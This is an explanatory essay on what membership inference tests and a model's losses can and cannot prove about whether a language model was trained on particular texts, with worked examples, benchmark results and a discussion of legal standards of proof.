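# What a model's internals can and cannot prove about its training data

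## What does it mean to say that a model was trained on particular data?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by running an enormous collection of writing, called the training data, through the program and adjusting it until its continuations resemble that writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and the companies behind them disclose little about what they trained on. Publishers, authors and firms that sell data often suspect that their material was included. They cannot look through the collection, so they look for traces in the model. They then make a provenance claim, which is a statement about where a model's training data came from. These claims range from vague to very exact, and it is easy to switch from one to the other without noticing. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what training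 does.

### How training works

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It calculates these token probabilities through many steps of arithmetic, using stored numbers called weights. A modern model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

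The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates training with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". At each position in the passage, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. After "There are few", for example, it makes "people" more probable.

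The size of the miss is the loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. For a passage of T tokens one takes the average:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all T tokens, of log p(token, given the tokens before it)

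A low loss means that the model predicts the passage well. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and training uses these rates to adjust the weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes in turning an input into a prediction. They differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. Pasting a document into a chatbot therefore does not train the model on it, though the company may later train on its chat logs.

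Training comes in stages, and a disputed text can enter at any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and other general text. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens prepared the model to handle long documents. Post-training turned the result into an assistant, first with example answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. Other companies may then fine-tune the finished model, which means continuing its training on their own material, such as medical text.

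The training stage matters because the same text makes up a different share of the data at each stage. A database of 60 million tokens would be about 0.001% of Olmo 3's pre-training data but 0.06% of its mid-training data. If a hospital software firm fine-tuned the model only on that database, it would be 100% of the fine-tuning data.

### Why the weights hold no list of sources

Every training example adjusts the same set of weights. The Copyright Office gives the example of two sentences that begin "There are few", one by Jane Austen that continues with "people" and one by Lemony Snicket that continues with "sights". Training on each sentence raises the probability of the word that follows "There are few" in that sentence, and the final weights reflect both. The training procedure doesn't record how much each sentence changed each weight.

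A model's weights are too small to contain all of its training text word for word. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pre-training text of the 7-billion-weight Olmo model at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token. At two bytes each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, about 1,700 times less. They can still contain some of the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, call a specific piece of training data "memorized" only when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, and they insist that much of what models learn is not memorized in this sense.

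A developer could in principle train a model to cite the documents it learned from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each document in a corpus of invented biographies, continued training an existing model on it, and then taught the model to cite the identifiers, with reasonable success. Standard pre-training does not include this step, so a chatbot asked "were you trained on my book?" predicts a reply rather than looking up the answer. According to *NanoKnow* (2026), finding where in the training data a model picked up a given fact is still an open research question, even for someone who has the data.

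### Three levels of access

How much an outsider can learn depends on what the developer lets them see.

An investigator who has only a model's text output can type prompts and read replies, as any customer can. Researchers call this label-only or black-box access, and *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) works under this restriction. An investigator who also has token probabilities can submit a text and compute the loss, which measures how well the model predicts it. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this grey-box access, which includes loss and probabilities but not weights or gradients. An investigator who has the full weights can run the model on their own machine, record its activations, compute gradients and train altered copies for comparison. Some developers, including Meta, distribute their models' weights.

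Developers who release a model's full weights usually don't release its training data. Olmo comes with both, so researchers in this area often use it. They can guess from the model's internals whether a text was in the training data, then check the guess against the data itself.

### The ladder of provenance claims

Suppose a publisher sells hospitals access to a database of 40,000 case reports on rare diseases, about 1,500 tokens each. Every report sets out a patient's history and test results and ends with a commentary by the publisher's editors. Readers without a subscription see only the first paragraph. A company now releases a model that is remarkably good at diagnosing rare diseases, and the publisher suspects the worst. It could claim any of the following:

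1. Subject: the model knows about rare diseases.
2. Source: the training data included text that derives from the database.
3. Dataset: the training data included some of the database's own text.
4. Work: the training data included this particular case report.
5. File: the training data included this exact file, which the company obtained from this place.

From the source claim upwards, each statement implies the one below it, so it cannot be more probable than that one. The subject claim is slightly different because it concerns what the model can do. Each step up is harder to establish because the evidence has to rule out new explanations.

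A high score on a medical exam supports only the subject claim, because a model trained on just textbooks, open journals and patient forums that cover the same diseases might do as well. To support the source claim, the publisher needs evidence of something that originated with it. For example, if its editors coined a five-grade severity scale for one syndrome and the model uses that scale, the scale must have come from them, directly or indirectly. But it may have reached the model through a review article that cites them, or through quiz questions that somebody wrote from the reports, without the company ever accessing the database.

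For the dataset claim, the publisher has to show that the model carries traces of the reports' wording, because ideas are no longer enough. Having 40,000 reports helps, since a signal too weak to mean anything for one report may become clear across all of them. But such a result wouldn't show which reports were in the training data, or how many, and the free first paragraphs could account for a good part of it.

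The claim that a model was trained on a particular work cannot draw on evidence from many texts. It rests on one short text, which may have appeared in training only once, among trillions of other tokens. If the author had already published the same report in an open journal, the journal copy would explain any traces in the model equally well. The term "work" is also imprecise. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that training examples do not map neatly onto complete works, because developers cut long texts into pieces, so part of a report can be in the training data without the rest.

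The file claim differs because it concerns which copy of a text the company used. Two files with identical text turn into identical tokens, which would produce identical weight updates and, in the end, identical weights. If a subscriber's download and a pirated copy have the same text, nobody can determine from the weights which one the company used. Only a difference between the copies, such as a scanning error or a subscriber's name in the footer, could show up in the weights. Otherwise the proof has to come from outside the model, from download logs, invoices or the testimony of whoever fetched the file.

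### How often a test is wrong

A dataset or work claim is a claim that certain texts were members of the training set. Any data outside the training set is a non-member. Membership inference tests use a model's behaviour or internals to guess whether a piece of data is a member. Researchers have been building these tests since 2017. Every test produces some kind of score and makes some mistakes.

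Suppose an investigator tests eight case reports on a model whose training data is known. The four reports that were in the training data (members) score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the four that were not (non-members) score 8, 5, 4 and 2. If the investigator labels every report scoring above 5.5 as a member, the test correctly identifies three of the four members, a true positive rate of 75%. It also wrongly flags one of the four non-members, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false positive, but the test then identifies only one of the four members.

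The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a test's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Here there are 16 pairs of one member and one non-member. The member with 9 outscores all four non-members, those with 7 and 6 outscore three each, and the one with 3 outscores only the lowest. The member therefore scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

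That toy result is about as good as the real ones. Shi and colleagues ran eighteen membership tests on OLMo 2 models, using carefully matched members and non-members, and the best average AUC was 0.68. Zhu and Yang report up to 0.97 from text output alone, but they tested something broader, which was whether the training data held information about a given person, anywhere and in any wording. A model can piece such knowledge together from scattered mentions without memorising any one of them. The two figures come from different models and different material, so they can't be compared directly, though the difference is in the direction we would expect from the ladder.

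For an accusation, the false positive rate matters more than the AUC. If the company had used none of the 40,000 reports and the publisher ran the toy test with the lower bar on all of them, the publisher would still get about 10,000 hits. A negative result doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on a text, either. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attempts to get a model to reproduce a text, since models do not memorise everything they train on and a given procedure will not extract everything they have memorised.

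### What counts as a member

All these rates depend on knowing which texts were in the training data, and that is less clear-cut than it looks. The strictest definition is exact membership, which requires the same sequence of tokens to occur in the training data. A curly quotation mark in place of a straight one breaks the match. Exact membership is also a matter of degree, because a sequence can occur once or many times. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) searched two public training collections for sentences from well-known novels and found one from *Moby Dick* about a hundred times in the first and about ten times in the second. These counts are minimums, because the search missed every copy with different punctuation.

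Near-duplicates can leave almost as strong a trace as exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted artificial 100-token passages into books, ten copies of each, and trained a model further on the books. A membership test reached an AUC of 0.90 when the ten copies were identical, 0.87 when each copy differed from the original in four tokens, and 0.68 when each differed in 32. The AUC for a passage that occurred only once was 0.59. Near-duplicates are common in real training data. In The Pile, a widely used training collection, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences also had a near-copy that differed by at most four tokens.

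Deleting a text from the training data does not necessarily remove its content. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could finish word for word when given the first half. They then removed every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. Some of these sequences remained in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others were predictable, such as a run of consecutive numbers. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Under the exact definition, none of the sequences was a member of the second training set, even though the content of many was still in it.

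Cooper and colleagues respond by making the tolerance part of the definition. The researcher chooses a length, a way of measuring how far two passages differ, and a maximum difference. A text is then a member if anything in the training data falls within that maximum. This is sensible, but researchers choose different limits. Shi and colleagues accept a text as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token runs occur in the training data, while an earlier benchmark set the limit at 80%. A case report that overlaps the training data by half would count as a non-member under the earlier benchmark but not under Shi and colleagues' rule.

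All of these measures compare wording, so they miss paraphrases and summaries. If a physician retells a case report in her own words on a blog, and the blog goes into pre-training, the model may learn the diagnosis, the sequence of tests and the editors' conclusion while seeing hardly a phrase of the report. One could define paraphrased membership by meaning instead, but a rare disease has a limited number of typical histories, so an independent report of a similar patient might also qualify. If the model learned the case from the blog, the publisher has grounds for at most a source claim, even if the model can recite every clinical detail.

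## What must evidence of training rule out?

Suppose the publisher runs one of its case reports through the company's model and gets a loss of 1.2, when most medical texts get about 2.0. The company answers that the report is easy to predict. The publisher then needs to know what loss the model would have given the report if the company had left it out of training. If that loss would have been 2.0, the result is strong evidence that the company trained on the report, but if it would still have been 1.2, the result is no evidence of that.

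Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can find this out for a large commercial model. A training-data proof is evidence meant to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on certain data. They conclude that no existing or future membership inference test can supply such a proof for ordinary text.

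### The null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence has to make implausible. Here the null hypothesis is that the developer did not train the model on the disputed data. This is imprecise because it leaves open what the developer trained on instead. A training set without the case report might contain a near-copy of it, or no medical text at all.

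Zhang and colleagues pin the hypothesis down with a thought experiment. A developer has collected a dataset D that includes the disputed text x, and flips a fair coin. On heads the developer deletes x, which leaves the dataset D₀. On tails x stays in, and the dataset is D₁. Nothing else changes. The two hypotheses are then:

- H₀ (null): the developer trained the model f on D₀, without x.
- H₁ (alternative): the developer trained f on D₁, with x.

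The disputed x can be one case report or the whole database. The investigator chooses a test statistic T(f, x), such as the loss on x, and a rejection region S, such as "any loss below 1.5". If T(f, x) falls in S, she rejects the null hypothesis and accuses the developer. Her error rates are:

false positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) falls in S], where f comes from training on D₀

true positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) falls in S], where f comes from training on D₁

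These probabilities range over training runs. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so a developer who trained on D₀ a hundred times would get a hundred slightly different models, each with its own loss on x. The false positive rate is the share of those models that would lead to a false accusation. The toy test on eight case reports instead used one model and several texts, and much of the dispute depends on that difference.

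With small models, researchers can measure the rate directly by training many copies with and without x. For a commercial model, outsiders know neither the training data nor the exact procedure, and could not afford the retraining even if they did. Retraining can be too expensive even when the data and procedure are public. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small, openly documented model, with some documents swapped in, and compared the result with the original. They could not afford to re-run the 4 trillion tokens of pre-training that came before it.

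### Other texts as stand-ins

Since investigators can't retrain the model, they usually run the test on texts that it has certainly not seen and report the share of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues object that this doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly accuse models trained without the text in question, x. In their example, models trained without x have a loss on x of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, by chance, while their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. An investigator who concludes that a model trained on x whenever its loss on x is below 0.5 has a true false positive rate of 50%. But she has only one model, so she tests it on a thousand other unseen texts, gets a loss of 1 each time, and reports a false positive rate of zero.

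The logic is right, but the example is extreme. Banaei and colleagues compared two official runs of the same recipe that differed only in the order of the data. On text that neither had trained on, the losses differed with a standard deviation of 0.0075, about a third of the average shift from training on a document once. Both runs started from the same pre-trained model, so this understates the random variation between full training runs. Still, it suggests that the choice of stand-ins is a bigger worry than random variation in training.

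The safest stand-ins are texts written after the model's cutoff date, when the developer stopped collecting data, but their content also differs from that of older texts. The publisher's newer case reports will mention drugs and gene names that did not exist earlier, and the model will predict them worse for that reason alone. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on some of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With the same model, members and membership test, the AUC was above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration and about 0.6 when they were other Biden titles.

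A larger sample doesn't fix this. About 90% of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues swapped in came from scientific papers on arXiv, and training on them made other arXiv papers more predictable too. The average loss on held-out papers fell by 0.042, and the loss on papers in the training data fell by only 0.023 more. When they compared sets of 13 held-out papers with unseen posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

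Even and colleagues propose a correction. They train a classifier to tell members from non-members by their text, then give more weight to the non-members that look like members. On the press statements, this lowered the AUC to about 0.6, in line with the fair comparison. The correction works only if every kind of text among the members has some counterpart among the non-members. It estimates how well a test performs across a population of texts, and Even and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover the effect of training on a single text. It also needs a set of known members, which a publisher in a dispute lacks.

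Another way to avoid the shift is to compare texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Matthieu Meeus and others, who took arXiv papers from the month before and the month after the cutoff of a model called OpenLLaMA. The two groups were well matched, since simple classifiers could not tell them apart. But the comparison can only support claims about texts from the month before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. A more serious problem is that the cutoff is the date of the newest data from any source. If the developer copied arXiv a year earlier, the training data included none of the papers from the last month, and the test will find nothing even though the developer used thousands of older papers.

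### Harry Potter and Leo Osborne

Unpublished drafts look like better stand-ins because they share the published text's author, subject and period, and the developer cannot have collected them from the web. Pratyush Maini and colleagues suggested using them for dataset inference, which tests a whole collection at once. If the model predicts the published version much better than the drafts, the author concludes that the published version was in the training data.

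An obvious weakness is that writers improve their drafts, so the final version may be easier to predict even if the model never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues think a less obvious weakness matters more. In their example, J.K. Rowling draws her hero's name at random from a list, so her first book could just as likely have appeared as *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. The two versions differ only in the name, so the unpublished one is close to an ideal draft for comparison.

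Suppose a developer collects text from the web and removes every excerpt from the Harry Potter books or, in a stronger case, uses only freely licensed material such as Wikipedia. The null hypothesis is then true. An investigator takes the text of the real book, replaces "Harry Potter" with "Leo Osborne" throughout, and compares the model's losses on the two versions. The model will very probably predict the real version better, because it has learned about Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles, reviews, news stories and fan writing, none of which mention Leo Osborne. The investigator then wrongly accuses the developer of training on the book.

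A fair comparison would require a world in which Rowling had published the other version. Creating it would mean replacing the name everywhere on the web, changing everything the books influenced, including the popularity of "Harry" as a baby name, and then retraining the model. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and their writing also goes into the training data. Zhang and colleagues point to authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books. A model that had seen only the books' Wikipedia pages might also be able to summarise them.

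This objection is strongest for famous works. If nobody ever quoted or discussed a case report, publishing it changed little else, so comparing it with its drafts gives stronger evidence. But the publisher would have to show that the report was never quoted or discussed.

Near-copies cause the same trouble in a more direct way, and retraining would not remove it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned many copies of a 2.8-billion-weight model on news articles, varying which articles and which near-copies went in. They set their test to a false positive rate of 1% using models that had seen neither the article nor anything close to it. They then applied the test to models that had seen other outlets' versions of an article but not the article itself. It wrongly flagged 99.7% of them. If a share π of the unused texts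 have a near-copy in the training data, the real false positive rate is

(1 − π) × (rate without near-copies) + π × (rate with near-copies)

If π is 10%, the supposed 1% becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 10.9%. Zhang and colleagues' coin flip removes only x, so any near-copies in D stay in D₀ and belong in the null hypothesis. An outsider doesn't know which near-copies D contains. A positive result can still support the weaker claim that the developer trained on some version of the article.

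A membership inference test can wrongly flag data that closely resembles the disputed items, and a defendant could exploit this in court. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine a trial in which the accused developer shows the judge that the test also flags lookalikes that were certainly not in training. In their experiments with image classifiers, the false positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They compare this with firearm matching, where examiners had a false positive rate of 0.02% when the right gun was always among their options, and 1.5% in a study without that guarantee.

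### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues do offer a test that needs no retraining, but the owner has to prepare for it before publication. A news publisher could draw a random nine-digit number for each article and print it on the page. Later it computes the model's loss on the real number and on all the alternatives, and sorts them from lowest to highest. It accuses the developer if the real number ranks among the lowest k. With N possible numbers, the lemma is:

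false positive rate ≤ k / N

To prove this, suppose the developer did not train on the number. Any model that could have resulted ranks the N candidates in some order, with at most k of them among the lowest k. The publisher drew its number uniformly at random, and the number did not influence the model, so the chance that it is one of those k is at most k/N. This bound holds for every model that training could have produced, so it holds on average over them. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zeros, so a number in the lowest 10 million gives a false positive rate of at most 1%, and one in the lowest thousand gives at most one in a million.

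The lemma rests on two assumptions. The first is that the owner draws x uniformly at random from the candidates. The second is that, if the developer did not train on x, the draw did not affect the rest of the training data or the training itself. Texts from after the cutoff violate the first assumption, since nobody chose at random which article to write before that date, and polished drafts violate it too. The Leo Osborne story satisfies the first assumption but violates the second.

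The bad model no longer matters here. If one candidate in a hundred is the unlucky text with the coin-flip loss, the publisher will draw it only 1% of the time, and the bound of k/N already accounts for that chance. This is why canaries, which are random strings planted in advance, can support a training-data proof when ordinary prose cannot. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked text and the extraction of long passages as evidence, for related reasons.

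### From error rates to probabilities

Even a trustworthy false positive rate is not the probability that an accusation is wrong. That also depends on how likely the accusation was before the test. The link between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the developer trained on the data than if not:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

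Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 5%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 40/5, or 8. If the publisher has reason to think that one in ten of its reports was in the training data, the odds for each report are 1 to 9 before the test. A positive result multiplies those odds by 8, which makes them 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. Out of 1,000 reports, the test would flag 40 of the 100 that the company used and 45 of the 900 that it didn't, so 40 of the 85 accusations would be right.

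A negative result tells the publisher even less. Its likelihood ratio is 60/95, or about 0.63, which lowers the probability from 10% to 6.6%.

As with the toy test, false hits increase with the number of texts tested. On 10,000 unused reports, this test would flag about 500. A list of 500 supposedly stolen reports would look convincing to anyone who didn't know how many the publisher had tested. Statisticians handle this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) tests each document against the null hypothesis that it was not in the training data, and controls this rate across the whole collection. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe their control of such errors as provable. However,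 their method judges each document against a set of known unseen data, so it needs unseen texts that are comparable to the disputed ones. Zhang and colleagues' objections apply equally to that set.

Even a good test can produce mostly false accusations if the tested documents were unlikely to be in the training data to begin with. Banaei and colleagues set their best-informed basic test to a false positive rate of 1%, where it caught 3.8% of the members. With those rates, 79% of the accusations would be right if half of the tested documents were members, but only 0.8% would be right if 0.2% were. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), which presents a way to mark data before release, reports a likelihood ratio of about 73 and notes that forensic statisticians commonly call anything above 10 strong evidence. Yet a ratio of 73 would raise a starting probability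 of 0.1% to only about 7%.

### Lower standards of proof

Civil courts don't usually require near-certainty. Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, puts the American standard, the preponderance of the evidence, in terms of probability: the claim must be more likely true than not, which people often read as above 50%. Copyright owners rarely have direct proof of copying, so they combine evidence that the defendant had access to the work with evidence of similarity. Chiba-Okabe proves that, under natural assumptions, stronger evidence of access lowers the degree of similarity that an owner needs to show. (A federal appeals court abandoned a version of this rule in 2020.)

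The same reasoning also helps the publisher. If its server logs make it 50% likely that the company copied a report and trained on it, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the probability to 89%. Even a starting probability of 12% would rise to 52%. This is a fair objection to Zhang and colleagues, who demand a very low false positive rate when a civil court might accept a higher one. If the odds start out even, any likelihood ratio above 1 makes it more likely than not that the company trained on the report. With a true positive rate of 40%, the publisher would only have to persuade the judge that the false positive rate is below 40%, and a rough argument might be enough.

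The argument would still depend on a false positive rate that nobody has measured. If the report has been widely quoted, or if near-copies are in circulation, that rate could well reach 40%, and then the test adds no evidence beyond the logs. *The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, requires an accusation to have a true positive rate of at least α and a false positive rate of at most β, and a court could adjust both thresholds. But the paper defines both rates over models trained with and without the disputed works, and it assumes that the accuser has the rest of the training data.

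Shifting the burden of proof to developers may be more practical. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) proposes that courts do this, or draw adverse inferences against developers, because developers hold the information. A developer can search its own training data, and searching for a particular text involves much less guesswork than estimating what a model would have done if it had not been trained on that text.

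*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a more modest request, for a publisher to get access to several of the developer's models. If models released before an article appeared cannot reproduce it and later models of similar size can, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation for the later models' success. This comparison keeps the text fixed and varies the model, which is closer to the null hypothesis than any set of borrowed texts. It can't rule out that the later models learned the article from other people's quotations. Rezaei and Liu would use membership tests mainly to guide the search for further evidence, and would let them count at trial only alongside information that rules out similar data.

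## Can a model's predictions on a text show that the text was in its training data?

Most membership inference tests use only a model's output, either its token probabilities or, where the developer hides those, the text it writes. They date back to a 2016 paper by Reza Shokri and three co-authors, who studied classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories). A classifier tends to be more confident about records it trained on. Shokri's team trained imitation classifiers on data they had chosen themselves, compared the predictions on training records with those on other records, and used the differences to infer whether a record was in the real classifier's training data. Researchers still call these tests "attacks" because the original concern was privacy, since a classifier trained on hospital records might reveal who had been a patient.

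A classifier may train on the same small dataset many times, whereas a language model often trains on a text only once. The text therefore leaves a much weaker trace, which is easier to confuse with something else.

### From loss to a membership score

In the simplest test, from 2018, the investigator computes the model's loss on a text and concludes that the text was in the training data if the loss falls below a threshold. But a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict, as the company objected in the publisher's case. Most later scores are designed to correct for this.

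One correction, from 2020, uses zlib, an ordinary file-compression program that shrinks text by exploiting repetition:

Zlib score = loss / size of the compressed text in bytes

A low score suggests that the text was in the training data. Suppose two reports of equal length have losses of 1.2 and 1.8 and compress to 2,000 and 4,000 bytes. Dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.0006 and 0.00045, so the second report seems more likely to have been in the training data despite its higher loss. The first was easy to predict mainly because it was repetitive.

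Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and others proposed in 2023 (not the Shi of *OLMO-DETECT*), looks only at the tokens that the model predicted worst. Unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gave very low probabilities, and training on the text should raise those probabilities. The investigator picks a percentage k, often 20, and averages over the least probable k% of the tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/n) × the sum, over the n least probable tokens in x, of log p(token, given the tokens before it)

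For a ten-token sentence and k = 20, n is 2, so the score uses only the two least probable tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is (−4.61 − 3.22)/2, or −3.91. If training had raised those probabilities to 0.05 and 0.20, the score would be −2.30. A higher score suggests that the sentence was in the training data.

Among the many variants, Min-K%++ also takes into account how the model spread its probabilities over the rest of the vocabulary at each position. ReCaLL puts passages known to be outside the training data in front of the text being tested and measures how much this changes the model's predictions, on the theory that the change is larger if the tested text was in the training data.

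### Why early results looked so good

Weijia Shi's team also released WikiMIA, a benchmark that many later papers used. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. A model released between those dates can't have trained on the later pages and very probably trained on the earlier ones. The best published test, Min-K%++, identified 43.2% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%.

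Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, separated the two groups without using the model being tested. They first classed a text as a member if it mentioned no dates from 2023 or later, and this caught 52.3% of the members at the same false positive rate. They then trained a simple classifier on the word counts of 80% of the texts, and it caught 94.7% of the members among the rest. Methods like these, which guess membership from the text alone, are called blind baselines. If a blind baseline beats a membership test, the test's score on that benchmark is no evidence that the model leaks anything about its training data.

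Das and colleagues used blind methods to beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks they examined. One benchmark compared all older arXiv papers with papers from a single month after the cutoff. Guessing that a paper was a member if everything it cited was from before 2022 caught 10.6% of the members with no false positives. The best membership test had caught 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. Even the adjacent months described earlier could be told apart to some extent. Papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a label from one conference's template. On that comparison, the blind method caught only 2.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, but the best membership test caught only 2.5%.

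Members and non-members can differ even when a benchmark doesn't separate them by date. The MIMIR benchmark takes its non-members from a held-out part of The Pile, after removing those that overlap too much with the training part. Because this filter applies only to the non-members, it makes them systematically different from the members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a word-count classifier can tell the two groups apart with an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of MIMIR's splits.

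### Results on matched texts

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training order and copies saved during training. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts used before and after a given point are random draws from the same pool. The researchers took a copy saved near the end of the first pass through the data and compared texts it had already trained on with texts still to come. Blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, as did nearly all of the six membership tests, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The highest AUC was 0.513, which is within the margin of error of guessing.

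The *OLMO-DETECT* benchmark, where the best AUC was 0.68, covers more kinds of text and includes models with up to 32 billion weights. Shi and colleagues drew non-members from the same sources as the training data, using either held-out portions or material that OLMo 2's developers had left over. For some sources, the developers had kept only texts above a quality threshold, so the researchers took non-members from just below it and members from just above. A search program then chose members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where dates were available, in date. The two groups had the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens. In every domain, a blind word-count classifier had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.5.

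With this matching, the Zlib score from 2020 tied for the best result, at 0.68, with a method that also trains on labelled examples. Min-K% scored 0.66 and plain loss 0.65, while the more elaborate Min-K%++ fell to 0.56. The methods that don't train on labelled examples averaged 0.58.

The results behind these averages varied widely by kind of text. Among the tests that worked reasonably well overall, the average AUC was 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and 0.90 on worked solutions to such problems, but 0.50 on academic papers. Neither mathematical content nor repetition alone explains the difference. Ordinary web pages about mathematics scored only 0.57. The general web pages in the sample had occurred nine times on average and scored 0.62, while another set of worked solutions had occurred 1.5 times and scored 0.74. The curated mathematics partly explains why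 these results look better than Pythia's. The 0.50 on academic papers is the most relevant figure for our publisher, because case reports are more like academic papers than school exercises.

Shi and colleagues then undid the matching by picking members at random while keeping the same non-members. This changed the AUC of individual tests by as much as 0.42. On web mathematics, the AUC of plain loss rose by 0.29 and that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A badly chosen comparison can therefore hide real evidence or create false evidence. An investigator who tries several scores on unmatched texts will probably find one that gives the desired answer.

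### Would better reference models help?

These results may be weak because the scores are too crude, or because a text that appears once in training leaves too little trace for any score to detect. Researchers can tell which explanation is right by running the best test they know, however much computation it takes.

The strongest candidates use reference models, which are models trained with or without the text in question. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, works like this:

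1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. Any given text x is then in the training data of about half of them.
2. Compute every reference model's loss on x. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on x and another to the losses of those that didn't.
3. Compute the suspect model's loss on x, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

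Λ(x) = p(loss, if the model trained on x) / p(loss, if it did not)

Suppose the losses average 1.9 for models that trained on the text and 2.0 for models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 1.85, the likelihood ratio is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125), or about 2.7. The comparison accounts for how hard the text is to predict, because it uses other models' losses on the same text. This procedure resembles Zhang and colleagues' coin flip, and outsiders can rarely carry it out on a commercial model for the same reasons.

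Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to test membership inference attacks. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights and were trained on C4, a public collection of web text. Most attacks used 128 reference models, since doubling the number to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Under normal conditions, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights, 0.547 for one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest. The attack clearly beats guessing, so text seen once leaves a trace, but even an investigator with implausibly good resources would get only modest results.

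Training texts are easier to detect when the model has seen them more than once. A model with 44 million weights that went through its data once gave an AUC of 0.620. When the same architecture was trained twice on half the data, which kept the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. Another model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. But at the very low false positive rates an accuser would want, the second pass did not noticeably raise the share of training texts detected.

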